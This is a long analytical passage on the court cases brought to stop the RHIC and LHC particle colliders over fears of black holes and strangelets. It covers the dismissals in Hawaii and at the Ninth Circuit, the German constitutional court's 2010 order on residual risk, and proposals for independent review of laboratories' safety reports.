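Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* helped to start the scare over RHIC, also sued to stop the collider. He filed his first suit in California in May 1999, two months before the magazine printed his letter, and a second in New York in 2000. As Cartlidge explained in *Law and the end of the world* (2010), the New York court threw out the second suit because Wagner was still pursuing the first. The Californian courts eventually dismissed the first because they had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. Neither suit led to a ruling on whether RHIC was dangerous.

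On 21 March 2008 Wagner sued again, this time over the LHC. Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and his fellow plaintiff, the Spanish science writer Luis Sancho, had no lawyer. They filed their complaint, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, in the federal district court in Hawaii. The defendants were the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (a government agency that funds research), the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, and CERN. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) reports that one of the two told the *New York Times* he had concentrated on the American defendants, did not know whether CERN would turn up, and had included it to save expense.

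In their complaint, Wagner and Sancho warned of strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles. They asked the court to halt the LHC immediately and then ban its operation permanently. They might have accepted less, since Computerworld's *downed hadron collider faces 21m repairs* described the suit as a call for more safety reviews before any experiments began.

### The two legal grounds

The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the American agencies had failed to follow the precautionary principle, a European policy that allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists are sure of it. Judge Helen Gillmor rejected this argument at a hearing on 2 September 2008. Tan, an editor at the *Michigan Telecommunications and Technology Law Review*, reported that she allowed no further discussion of it. In her written order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et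 al*, Gillmor (2008) explained that neither of the European documents the plaintiffs cited had become part of American law, by treaty or otherwise.

The other ground was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. The agency publishes an environmental impact statement describing the expected effects, ways to reduce them, and alternatives to the project. An agency that is unsure whether it needs a full statement can write a shorter assessment first. If the assessment finds nothing serious, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and proceeds. Wagner and Sancho complained that the American agencies had never prepared a statement for the LHC or given the public a chance to comment on one.

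The Act was a weak tool for stopping a collider. It requires an agency to study the harm a project may do but doesn't limit how much harm is acceptable. Johnson points out that even a complete victory would only have paused the project while the agencies wrote their statement, although opponents might have used the time to rouse the public. The agencies might not have needed long, because they already maintained that the LHC was completely safe. Bruce Strauss, a Department of Energy official, had attached the LSAG report to his evidence. CERN had published that report in June 2008, the month the government asked Gillmor to dismiss the case. The American government was therefore offering the court CERN's assessment of its own machine. Like CERN, the government denied that there was a risk, so it never had to claim that it was entitled to accept one.

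### Was the LHC an American project?

An agency has to prepare a statement only for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Gillmor thought her court could hear the case only if American support for the LHC was a major federal action. Earlier judges had set no exact threshold, but they had looked at how much of a project's money came from the federal government and how much control the government had over it.

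The United States had given $531 million towards building the LHC, of which $450 million came from the Department of Energy and $81 million from the National Science Foundation. The government put the total cost at $5.84 billion, which made the American share about 9 per cent. In earlier cases, courts had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10 per cent, 6 per cent or 1.6 per cent. Gillmor noted that other documents gave a much higher total cost, which would have made the American share smaller.

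American control was even more limited. Under an agreement of December 1997, the United States helped to build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four detectors. In return it received an observer's seat on the CERN Council, with no vote and no say in running the machine. By 2008 it had finished its part of the construction, and CERN had the components. At the hearing, Wagner and Sancho disputed this account of American influence but offered no substantial written evidence against it.

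On 26 September Gillmor dismissed the whole case for lack of jurisdiction (578 F. Supp. 2d 1258). The LHC had circulated its first beam on 10 September and had since broken down. ABA Journal's *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction* remarked that the first test had proved the plaintiffs' claims untrue "so far", but the test had not proved this, because the machine had not yet collided any particles.

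Gillmor's decision is hard to fault on control. Her funding test is stranger when the alleged harm is the end of the world, because a government's share of the cost has no bearing on how dangerous the project is. The regulation she quoted includes among major federal actions those "with effects that may be major", if they are also potentially subject to federal control. She considered the control and the funding but not the effects. The same approach would probably have given a different result for RHIC, because the Department of Energy owned the laboratory that housed it.

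Timing also made American support harder to challenge. The agencies had budgeted $135 million over two years to help operate the LHC, plus $87 million for the detectors, but Gillmor refused to count money they had not yet spent. The government argued that Wagner and Sancho had sued too late over the money already spent. It said that any duty to study the project arose when the agencies committed themselves in 1997 or 1998, and that the six-year limit for suing therefore expired in 2003 or 2004. That was about when Unruh and Schützhold questioned whether black holes must evaporate. Gillmor did not rule on the deadline. If she had accepted it, people who first learned of the black-hole problem from that work would have had almost no time to sue.

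Cuniberti, a legal scholar, was disappointed that Gillmor could dismiss the case on purely domestic grounds. The plaintiffs might have argued that a federal court had jurisdiction because federal agencies were parties, or because the parties came from different places, but they raised neither point, though it was their job to do so. A state court might also have had jurisdiction. But as Johnson explains, the plaintiffs would still have needed to show that CERN was breaking some law by switching on the machine. No law obviously prohibited this, because no regulator had set safety standards for colliders.

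### Whose decision it was

Gillmor did not treat the plaintiffs as cranks. She wrote that their case reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". But Congress had not passed the Act so that people could hold this debate in federal court. She quoted a Supreme Court ruling of 1983, in a dispute over nuclear power, that "the political process, and not NEPA, provides the appropriate forum" for disagreements about policy. (NEPA is the Act's usual abbreviation.)

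She therefore thought elected politicians should decide. This view is respectable, but it fits badly with her finding that the United States had minimal control over the LHC. If the American government had so little influence over the machine, voters could hardly affect it through their government. Congress could have refused the construction money in the 1990s, but by 2008 the agencies had spent it.

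Sancho claimed victory anyway. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* quotes him calling the suit "an unbelievable success" that had pushed CERN into a safety study. James Gillies, CERN's spokesman, called this "absolute nonsense". The dates support Gillies, because CERN had set up the LSAG in 2007, the year before the suit. The lawsuit may have made CERN keener to publish, but neither man's remarks provide evidence of that.

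### The physicists' brief

The physicists Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a case offer the judge information or argument. Glashow and Wilczek had won Nobel Prizes. Wilczek had also brought up strangelets in 1999 and co-written the Brookhaven report. Computerworld reported that he received death threats during the LHC scare.

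Gillmor refused the brief at first. It came without affidavits or other proof that the three men had been involved in it, and she called it "unsupported argument". They supplied affidavits later in September, and she accepted the brief on the day of her ruling. She wrote that she had considered it, but her reasoning about money and control did not depend on it.

When Wagner appealed, the physicists filed again because they believed he had misrepresented their first brief as support for his side. According to *But the World Might Explode*, a summary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which represented them, they argued that Wagner had suffered no injury particular to himself and that his claim was speculative and had no geographical connection to the United States. They also argued that withdrawing the American tenth of the funding would not stop the LHC.

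The argument about geography is odd, since a black hole that consumed the Earth would consume Hawaii too. The brief's argument about money was stronger. Its central question was whether someone can sue based on a hypothesis "contradicted by all credible scientific evidence". A court cannot answer that without first accepting that the evidence does contradict the hypothesis, so the physicists were asking the judges to rely on a conclusion about the physics in order to avoid a trial about it.

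### The appeal

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in Honolulu in June 2010 and ruled on 24 August. By then the LHC had been colliding protons for about nine months. The judges upheld the dismissal, but for a different reason: Wagner lacked standing. The government had also argued this in 2008, but Gillmor had left the question undecided.

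To have standing to sue under American law, a plaintiff must show that he has suffered or faces a real injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling in his favour would probably put it right. According to the ruling, which the particle-physics magazine Symmetry printed in full, Wagner met none of these requirements.

Wagner formally complained that the agencies had skipped a procedure, but the judges also required him to show a "credible threat of harm". They wrote that he had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury.

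The judges were very likely right that the LHC posed no credible threat, but they did not explain how they knew. The ruling does not mention cosmic rays, the LSAG report or any probability, and it does not say how likely a disaster has to be before the fear of it stops being speculative. That omission matters more here than in an ordinary case, because a rule based only on the likelihood of harm ignores how large the harm would be. A court might reasonably call a one-in-a-million chance of a broken leg speculative, but the same chance of killing everyone alive in 2010 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

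American judges have sometimes taken the size of the harm into account. Johnson describes a 1946 case in which a railway in Kentucky sued a coal company that was removing the pillars holding up its mine. The railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, partly because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

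Taken literally, that sentence would have stopped the LHC and most other activities. The railway also had a much stronger case than Wagner. The trial judge had found that slipping was possible and even probable, landslides were a familiar hazard, and the railway owned the track below. Wagner's case required several unproven claims about physics to all be true. Still, the Kentucky case shows that a low probability of harm did not have to defeat a claim, and the judges in Honolulu could have explained why it defeated Wagner's.

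CERN had proposed and built the collider, and the United States had only observer status, so the judges concluded that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the missing environmental statement.

This is true of almost any missing statement, because a statement can prevent harm only by changing what an agency does. It is more useful to ask whether the agencies could have prevented the harm if a study had changed their minds. By 2010 they clearly could not. In 1997, before they had paid for the magnets and detectors, they might have had some influence, although the physicists argued in their brief that the LHC did not depend on American money. The judges did not discuss the earlier date.

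**Redress.** The judges wrote that even if Wagner had won, an order against the American government would not have affected CERN, which owned and ran the machine. CERN "has never been properly served", meaning that the plaintiffs had not validly delivered the legal papers to it, so it was not a party to the case.

This is the strongest part of the ruling, and Wagner and Sancho were partly to blame for it. In July 2008 they asked the court to treat CERN as having lost by default because it had not replied, and in August they sought a permanent injunction. The Swiss embassy then wrote that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint. Johnson thinks better-prepared plaintiffs could have brought CERN before an American court. Its immunity does not extend to the United States, and its business in Illinois, where Fermilab was due to handle about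 an eighth of the LHC's data, was enough to give a court there jurisdiction. But CERN could have ignored an order from Illinois. To enforce it at the collider, the plaintiffs would probably have needed the Swiss or French courts, where CERN does have immunity.

### What the judges left undecided

No American court ruled on whether the LHC could make a dangerous black hole, whether CERN's safety case was sound, or how large a risk to the whole world would be acceptable. The courts threw out the case, as officials and newspapers later mentioned, but the dismissal was not evidence that the LHC was safe.

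A judge who reached those questions would have found them hard. Under one common American test for a temporary halt, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the halt would cause far more hardship than granting it. Johnson finds the hardships easy to compare. A halt would idle thousands of people and delay discoveries for years, but if the plaintiffs were right, refusing one would mean the loss of the Earth. The decision would then depend on whether the questions were serious, and a judge cannot tell without understanding the physics or deciding which physicists to trust. Johnson admitted that after long study he could follow much of the argument but could not say which side was right. He later proposed ways for judges to decide which physicists to trust.

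### A harm that everyone shares

The standing rule suits harms that fall on some people and not others. If a factory poisons a river, only the people downstream can sue. The destruction of the Earth would harm everyone. In its 2008 motion, the government argued that the plaintiffs had shown no "concrete and particularized" injury. As Tan summarised the argument, Sancho had alleged no personal harm, because the LHC could hurt him only by destroying the whole world.

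The Ninth Circuit did not adopt this reasoning, which is hard to defend because it would prevent anyone from suing over the largest possible harm. The judges rejected Wagner's injury because it was speculative, and never wrote that it was too widely shared. A future plaintiff with better evidence of a danger to everyone could therefore still argue that the ruling does not bar their suit.

That plaintiff would have trouble with the timing, though. For most harms, a court can turn away a plaintiff who fears an injury and hear the case if the injury happens. The owner of a damaged house can then claim its value, and the next builder will be more careful. But a suit over extinction can only be brought beforehand, when the defendant can always call the injury speculative.

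There are still good reasons for the rule. Anyone can imagine a way for the world to end, as the inventor of the pencilets showed, and without some filter anyone who did could tie up a laboratory in court. The stakes would always look infinite, so no delay would seem too long. Judges are also poorly placed to tell serious fears from silly ones. A hearing on a temporary halt can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice, and John Ellis of the LSAG suggested that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the main paper on black holes. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist whom Cartlidge interviewed, worried that a project's fate might "rest on a silver tongue" and that opposing lawyers would give weight to claims with no scientific support.

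These are good reasons for judges to be reluctant to overrule physicists about physics. They are less convincing on how much risk is acceptable, which Gillmor sensibly wanted politicians to decide.

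## 2008–2012: the European courts and the German constitutional ruling

European opponents of the LHC had an advantage over Wagner because their own governments had votes on the CERN Council and could at least ask it to run the machine more cautiously. CERN's immunity still protected the laboratory, so the opponents argued on human rights grounds that states had a duty to protect their lives. They lost every time, but Germany's highest court explained at some length how much risk of a worldwide disaster a state may allow, which no American court had done.

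| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2008 | European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | Refused to delay the start; left the claim about the right to life open |
| 8 September 2008 | Administrative court, Cologne | Refused an urgent order against the German government |
| 11 November and 17 December 2008 | Higher administrative court, Münster | Rejected the appeals |
| 18 February 2010 | Federal Constitutional Court, Karlsruhe | Declined to take the constitutional complaint |
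| 27 January 2011 | Cologne again, in the full proceedings | Suggested a safety conference at the hearing, but refused to restrict the LHC |
| 16 October 2012 | Münster again | Rejected the claim |

Pappas's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* also mentions a defeat in a Swiss court. This is probably a misreading of a report by the news agency AFP, *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), which describes an attempt "to stop the work of CERN in Switzerland" at the constitutional court in Karlsruhe, Germany.

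### Strasbourg, days before the first beam

The group that went to Strasbourg included Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen, who had spent the summer warning that black holes from the LHC could swallow the Earth. KET, Germany's committee of particle physicists, had replied in a press release of 1 August 2008, *Der LHC ist sicher* ("The LHC is safe"), that this was out of the question.

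The applicants complained that CERN's risk analysis did not follow the standard rules. They also wanted to start a debate about such experiments, according to Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine*. A ruling could take a long time and the first beam was due on 10 September, so they asked for "interim measures" to keep the machine off until the court had decided, as Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* reported.

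The court refused the request within days. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that CERN welcomed the refusal, although the judges had yet to consider whether the LHC violated the right to life. Markus Goritschnig, a spokesman for the campaigners, called the refusal "not a negative sign as such" in Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, replied that the case contained "the same arguments that we have seen before". The main claim was still pending in October, when Tan (2008) described the American case as finished.

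The refusal effectively decided the matter, because a later judgment would come too late to prevent the destruction of the Earth that the applicants feared. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether it thought the danger too remote, the evidence too weak or the request unsuitable for an urgent order. When the German constitutional judges considered the same question in 2010, they cited no Strasbourg ruling on the LHC.

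### A citizen against the Federal Republic

The German case began in Cologne. The complainant was the woman from Zurich who wanted the German government to press CERN for lower collision energies. The constitutional court did not publish her name, but the campaign group LHC Safety Review identified her as Gabriele Schröter in *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*.

*Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), a paper for the German parliament's research service, discussed the fear of black holes. Lübbert finished it in June and revised it on 5 September, three days before the Cologne court refused Schröter's request. Such papers inform members of parliament but do not express the parliament's own view, so this one was not a political decision about the risk.

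The Cologne and Münster judges rejected Schröter's case for similar reasons. They did not think harm to her was likely enough. They found that the government had identified and assessed the risks as far as it needed to, and had then used its discretion in deciding not to intervene. They saw no sign that it had excluded a relevant kind of disaster from the start. Schröter then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that these decisions violated her right to life and physical integrity under Article 2 of the German constitution.

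### The order of 18 February 2010

Three judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to take the case in an order of thirty numbered paragraphs (2 BvR 2502/08). In their view, the case raised no new constitutional question because two older decisions on nuclear power had already settled the law. They still set out what a state must do about a possible catastrophe before explaining why Schröter's complaint failed.

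The judges first had to decide whether she had filed her complaint too early. Her full case in Cologne was still pending, and people normally have to finish in the ordinary courts before complaining to Karlsruhe. The judges made an exception (paragraph 8) because CERN was restarting the machine after a break, and no final judgment was likely before it reached the energy she feared. If she was right, she would by then have lost her rights for good. The American judges who found that Wagner lacked standing had not discussed this problem.

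### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

The German constitution requires the state to protect human life from others as well as to refrain from taking it. Courts usually give the authorities a lot of freedom in how they do this. Under paragraph 11, the state breaches its duty only if it has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of their purpose.

Paragraph 12 makes the duty stricter for large harms. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. The judges gave no formula, but an invented example shows how far such a rule could go. Suppose the state must act when a chemical plant has a yearly one-in-10,000 chance of killing a hundred people, which is 0.01 expected deaths. If the threshold falls in exact proportion to the number of people at risk, then with seven billion people at risk the state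 must act at a yearly chance of

0.01 ÷ (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>,

or about one in 700 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for colliders, one in a trillion a year, would just pass. Dar and colleagues' main limit for RHIC would be about 1,400 times too high.

For a disaster of "apocalyptic" size, the judges replaced the sliding scale with a fixed requirement that the state of science and technology "practically exclude" such an outcome as a consequence of a scientific project. They based this on the court's 1978 decision about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The phrase is demanding, but nobody can convert it into a number, so a physicist could not tell from the order whether a probability of one in a trillion was low enough.

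### What the state must act on, and what everyone must bear

In paragraph 13 the judges distinguished dangers from residual risk. If there is reasonable doubt, even on established scientific premises, about whether an activity will cause harm, the authorities must make every effort to recognise the danger early. If the harm would be catastrophic or apocalyptic, the state must also take suitable precautions and stop taking part in the activity itself. This duty applies when someone can give an intelligible account of how the disaster might happen, and either scientists are discussing the possibility or experts cannot completely exclude it.

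Residual risk is the uncertainty that remains beyond reasonable doubt. Human knowledge is limited, so nobody can rule out future harm with absolute certainty. The judges wrote that all citizens of a society built on science and technology have to bear this risk. Paragraph 14 allows the state to accept it when supporting research, which the constitution also protects. Otherwise large experiments in basic science would hardly be possible, because nobody can fully rule out surprises in unexplored territory. In return, the authorities must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk.

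The judges used "residual risk" to mean uncertainty that nobody can connect to a reasoned account of how the harm would come about. Engineers often use the term differently, for the risk that remains after they have installed safety measures, and they may know the size of that risk quite well. Under the judges' definition, a vague worry that physics might hold an unknown hazard is residual risk, even though nobody can estimate its probability. But if experts found a real process with even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, that would be a danger and the state would have to act.

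The hidden mistakes in safety arguments that worried Ord and his colleagues would therefore mostly count as residual risk. In paragraph 22 the German judges agreed that scientific knowledge is never final, and called it the latest state of "unrefuted possible error". But the Oxford group wanted the chance of such an error estimated, whereas the judges allowed the government to rely on what science currently treats as well established. This is understandable, because a court has no good way to measure how often physicists are wrong. It fits rather badly with paragraph 12, though. If the threshold falls to almost nothing when everyone's life is at stake, it is hard to ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that the safety case is flawed without asking what would happen if it were.

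Paragraph 13 can also be read literally, and on that reading Schröter might have won. Giddings and Mangano had discussed how a black hole might destroy the Earth, Plaga still claimed that their argument had gaps, and Germany took part in the project. The judges avoided ruling for Schröter by being strict about what counts as a warning.

### What counts as a warning

The judges wrote in paragraph 15 that a complainant must first show that a danger exists, and that a few isolated warnings are not enough. She also cannot demand that the state disprove every warning in public circulation before an experiment starts. Without a minimum standard, they explained in paragraph 16, officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

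Under the standard in paragraph 24, general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. Anyone who claims a reasonable doubt must address the attempts to refute it, and in a field as advanced as physics the argument must reach a professional level. It also must not rely on assumptions that contradict the field's accepted background knowledge.

The judges said Schröter had relied on a theorem that did not matter for the LHC's safety. They did not name it, but they may have meant Hawking's, since CERN's case no longer depended on black holes evaporating. She had added ideas about an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity" that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

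The judges added in paragraph 25 that a warning fails if its author has invented a chain of causes for one experiment and nobody can test that chain independently. If courts accepted such warnings, opponents could stop any research project by making up a disaster to suit it. The "pencilets" in the parody of Ord's argument would fail this test because their inventor designed them only for dropped pencils.

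These requirements apply however large the feared harm is. Under paragraph 26, even a complainant who warns of the destruction of the Earth must show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster. This is compatible with the sliding scale in paragraph 12, which reduces how probable a disaster must be before the state has to act, but not how coherent the account of it must be. A well-argued warning of a very unlikely disaster could therefore succeed.

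This test is a sensible answer to people who say that infinite stakes justify any precaution. It is also better than the American judges' dismissal of "speculative" fears, because future complainants can see what they have to prove. But the rule against contradicting accepted knowledge is risky when the worry is that accepted knowledge is wrong. A geologist in Kelvin's day who suspected an unknown source of heat inside the Earth might have failed the test despite being right.

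The demand for professional argument also means that most citizens cannot warn a court unless they find an expert who agrees with them. Plaga, whom the order does not name, came much closer to meeting that standard than Schröter did, since he was an astrophysicist who answered his critics in technical detail. His factor of 10<sup>23</sup> would have been a serious problem in court too, but judges would have found it harder to call his warning incoherent.

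### Who weighs the science

Schröter also complained that the government had adopted the majority view among physicists without checking it. The judges rejected this in paragraphs 18 to 22. The government has to consider every defensible scientific view, but it doesn't have to follow every one. Weighing them is the government's job, and the courts only check how it has done so, because they cannot settle a scientific controversy themselves. The judges cited a 1983 decision about stationing American nuclear missiles in West Germany to support the idea that judges lack standards of their own in such matters.

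The judges reasoned that a doubt does not become a legal reason to intervene merely because the majority of physicists cannot disprove it. They observed that physicists argue all the time, and that no experiment could go ahead if any unrefuted theory could stop it. In the judges' summary of the dispute, the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted its models, which depended on many uncertain premises, while the majority thought those premises impossible and the predicted disasters refuted.

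That summary is too favorable to the majority, because Giddings and Mangano thought a stable, neutral black hole very unlikely but did not rule it out. The judges mentioned white dwarfs and neutron stars in paragraph 4, so they knew of the argument meant to address that possibility, but they did not examine how it worked or how secure it was.

The judges also accepted that the government had assessed the risk, though they described no German study. Their order required officials to exhaust the available sources of knowledge, but it isn't clear what this adds if officials may rely on a safety report that CERN itself commissioned. Much like Gillmor in Hawaii, the judges wanted to leave the decision to politics. Their position was more consistent than hers, because Germany could at least vote on CERN's programme.

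### Reactors and colliders

German courts had developed most of these rules in disputes over nuclear reactors, but the judges explained in paragraph 26 why the comparison did not help Schröter. In the reactor cases, everyone agreed that a reactor contains enough radioactivity to kill people, and argued only about whether engineers could keep it under control. The parties in the LHC case disagreed about whether the danger existed at all.

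The order also notes that the legislature knew the dangers of nuclear power. A parliament that passes a law on reactors, knowing what an accident could do, has made a decision about the risk. Even if the decision is bad, voters can identify who made it and complain. Nobody had made a comparable decision about black holes, which the Council had not considered when it approved the LHC.

The judges relied on nuclear law when they left the scientific assessment to the government, but set it aside when Schröter needed to show a recognised danger. For the first step, they cited an earlier ruling under Germany's Atomic Energy Act. Both steps are defensible, though the case for trusting officials is stronger when a licensing law requires them to look for hazards than it was for the LHC.

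### Did Germany accept a tiny risk?

Someone who reads only certain passages of the order could conclude that the judges allowed Germany to accept a very small risk to the planet. According to these passages, the state may accept residual risks in order to support research, and everyone has to bear them. Under paragraph 22, the government and the legislature are responsible for permitting research along with its uncertainties.

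However, the judges did not need that conclusion to dismiss the complaint, which they found inadmissible because Schröter had not plausibly shown that her right to life might be in danger. They therefore never had to weigh a danger against the value of the research. According to paragraph 21, the government held that science had ruled the danger out, so it can hardly have decided to accept it. The better reading is that the judges found that no risk had been shown, and that their remarks on residual risk explain why the state did not have to provide absolute certainty.

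Even on the more permissive reading, the judges did not approve a known small risk. Suppose CERN had reported a one-in-a-billion chance that a well-understood process would destroy the Earth, which amounts to about seven expected deaths. Experts could then not have completely excluded the disaster, so paragraph 13 would apparently have required Germany to take precautions or withdraw its support. The government's lawyers could have replied that one in a billion is "practically" excluded, and the order does not settle which side would be right.

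This gives a laboratory a good reason not to estimate the risk, even if an honest estimate would be as low as one in a billion. If its scientists publish a probability, they turn an uncertainty that citizens have to bear into a possibility that the state may have to act on. They avoid this if they write that there is "no conceivable danger", as CERN's assessors did. Nothing suggests, however, that CERN chose its words with German law in mind.

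In paragraph 27, the judges left open whether the duty to protect applies at all when the danger comes from an international organisation of which Germany is a member. They did not need to decide this because they had rejected the warning, but it would be the first problem for anyone who brought a stronger one. Germany had only one of the twenty votes on the Council, so it could not limit the collider's energy alone. But under paragraph 13 the state must stop taking part in a sufficiently dangerous activity, and Germany could have voted against higher energies or tried to withdraw its money. If the duty did not apply, people in Germany would have no obvious court to go to, because CERN is immune and their own government would have no duty to protect them from this danger.

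AFP reported the order on 9 March under the headline *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), though Schröter did not have to prove that. She lost because she was, in the words quoted by AFP, "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". On 30 March, the LHC began colliding protons at 7 TeV, about three times its previous energy.

### Cologne and Münster again

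The order ended only the urgent proceedings, so Schröter's full case went ahead in Cologne. Rössler dated the hearing to 27 January 2011 in a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats to human survival. According to LHC Safety Review, he debated two scientists representing CERN in a three-hour session. This was probably the closest any of the courts came to hearing the physics argued in person.

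The presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, then suggested that it "should be possible to discuss the various safety aspects" of the 2003 and 2008 reports at a safety conference. The campaigners announced that a German court had called on the government to hold one, and Rössler wrote that the judge had "strongly advised" it. The words they quoted are milder, an opinion that a conference should be possible rather than an order to organise one. Still, after listening to both sides for three hours, the judge evidently thought the subject deserved more public discussion, even though his court refused to restrict the machine.

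The court refused because the dangers Schröter described were still only theoretical. Her lawyer, Olaf Möhring, replied that CERN's safety reports "also rely on mere theories". This is a fair objection to the court's reasoning, since a theoretical argument can still be a good one. It is less convincing as a criticism of the reports, which also rely on observations of stars. Möhring added that even a layman could see how cosmic rays differ from the LHC's collisions. They do differ, but Giddings and Mangano had written their paper largely to address that problem.

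By then Rössler put the risk at 8 per cent if the machine kept running, while CERN, by his account, put it at zero. He thought the Earth might shrink to two centimetres across, roughly the size of a black hole with the Earth's mass, in perhaps five years. Taken at face value, his 8 per cent meant more than 500 million expected deaths.

The higher administrative court in Münster ended the case on Tuesday 16 October 2012. Stranger Dimensions' *Woman Tries (And Fails) To Shut Down Large Hadron Collider* (2012) reported it the next day. The judges noted that CERN's own safety reports had ruled out any danger to life. According to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, they found "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports" and added that nobody had presented "conclusive evidence" against them. The German word translated as "conclusive" may well have been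 *schlüssig*, which the constitutional judges had used to mean coherent. If so, the Münster court set a much lower standard than the English suggests.

Rössler understood the judgment as a rule about the burden of proof. In another post for the Lifeboat Foundation, he complained that opponents now had to prove that the LHC was actually making dangerous black holes before they could lawfully object. In his view, the German courts had let CERN gamble in the meantime. The justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne and Münster, said that according to the state of science a hazard from the LHC was "impossible", in a machine translation quoted by Pappas. The original word was probably *ausgeschlossen* ("excluded"), which the constitutional court had used in its test for an apocalyptic disaster. But the court had required only that science *practically* exclude such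 a disaster, and the ministry's sentence, at least in translation, lacks that qualification.

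## 2004–2023: proposals for outside review of experts' safety reports

The court in Münster rejected Schröter's claim because CERN's own safety reports had found no danger. The judges seem to have had little else to rely on, since a judge cannot check ninety pages of calculations about black holes, and most of the people who can have a stake in the collider. In his 2009 article on the case, Johnson wrote that most possible expert witnesses feared for either their livelihoods or their lives.

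Choosing reviewers from outside CERN's staff would not have helped much. Johnson draws on the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who described particle physicists as a small community whose members are always visiting one another's laboratories. A physicist who doesn't work at CERN may still have friends there or hope to run an experiment there.

### Posner's review board

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which weighed RHIC's costs against its benefits, Richard Posner proposed requiring researchers in certain hazardous fields, including collider physics, to submit their projects to a federal board. The board could forbid a project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Posner also wanted lawyers to learn enough science to take part in such decisions.

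During the two collider disputes, no American official had a clear duty to decide how much risk to the world was too much. Posner's board would have had that duty. It could have stopped RHIC, but its power over the LHC would have covered only the American contribution. It would also have needed advice from physicists, and Posner thought career concerns could influence scientists' judgement where the science was uncertain. Johnson reported that a web search confirmed that scientists who wrote Brookhaven's safety report had gone on to do research at RHIC.

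### Why the ordinary legal tests break down

Johnson wanted to use existing courts, but he first had to explain why their usual methods would fail. When one side fears the end of the world, the decision on a temporary halt depends on whether that fear raises "serious questions", and a judge who can't follow the physics has to ask experts.

American judges screen scientific testimony under rules that the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). They consider whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Johnson found that none of these criteria helps with the LHC. The decisive test of Plaga's or Rössler's theory would destroy the world if the theory were right, and years of operation without harm would not strictly prove that the next year is safe. He overstates this a little, because astronomers can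 test some of the premises, such as the ages and masses of white dwarfs.

Peer review seems to favour CERN, since a leading journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper and the usual journals rejected Plaga's. But the Supreme Court valued review because it exposes mistakes, and Plaga's paper had received plenty of hostile attention online. General acceptance favours CERN even more clearly, but Johnson considered this test circular, because the plaintiffs were complaining that the physics community had misjudged the risk of its own experiment. If that community had agreed with them, there would have been nothing to sue over. A judge could not solve this by excluding all particle physicists, since the plaintiffs needed particle physics to claim that there was a danger.

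Cost-benefit analysis fails for a different reason. Suppose the loss of the Earth is infinite. If "no risk of any significance" means a probability of zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero. If it means one in a trillion, the expected loss is

10<sup>−12</sup> × ∞ = ∞.

The verdict then depends entirely on how the judge translates a phrase into a number. Putting a finite price on the Earth is not much better, because the result still depends on guesses. Posner's figures gave RHIC a net loss of $100 million, and Johnson turned this into a net gain of $1.1 billion by changing two of the guesses. Johnson also pointed out that American law generally awards no damages for death itself, only for the losses of surviving relatives or for suffering beforehand, so by that logic a quick end of the world would lead to no damages.

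### Judging the work without judging the physics

Johnson therefore suggested that judges roughly estimate the chance that a safety report's argument is flawed, without trying to find the flaw. This chance is one of the terms in Ord and colleagues' formula. His model was the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam had damaged its wing. The investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. Johnson thought courts could examine an organisation in this way before a disaster, and he proposed four lines of inquiry.

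Under *defective theoretical groundings*, a judge would ask how new the underlying theory is and how fast it is changing. Johnson's main evidence is the sequence of safety arguments between 1999 and 2008, in which physicists first denied that colliders could make black holes, then relied on Hawking radiation, and finally turned to white dwarfs. He listed these arguments in a table, with question marks for the fate of the latest one. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee claimed that the case rested on "firmly established theory", but Ellis had called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Don Lincoln of Fermilab wrote in the same book that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales and that the LHC posed "precisely zero risk".

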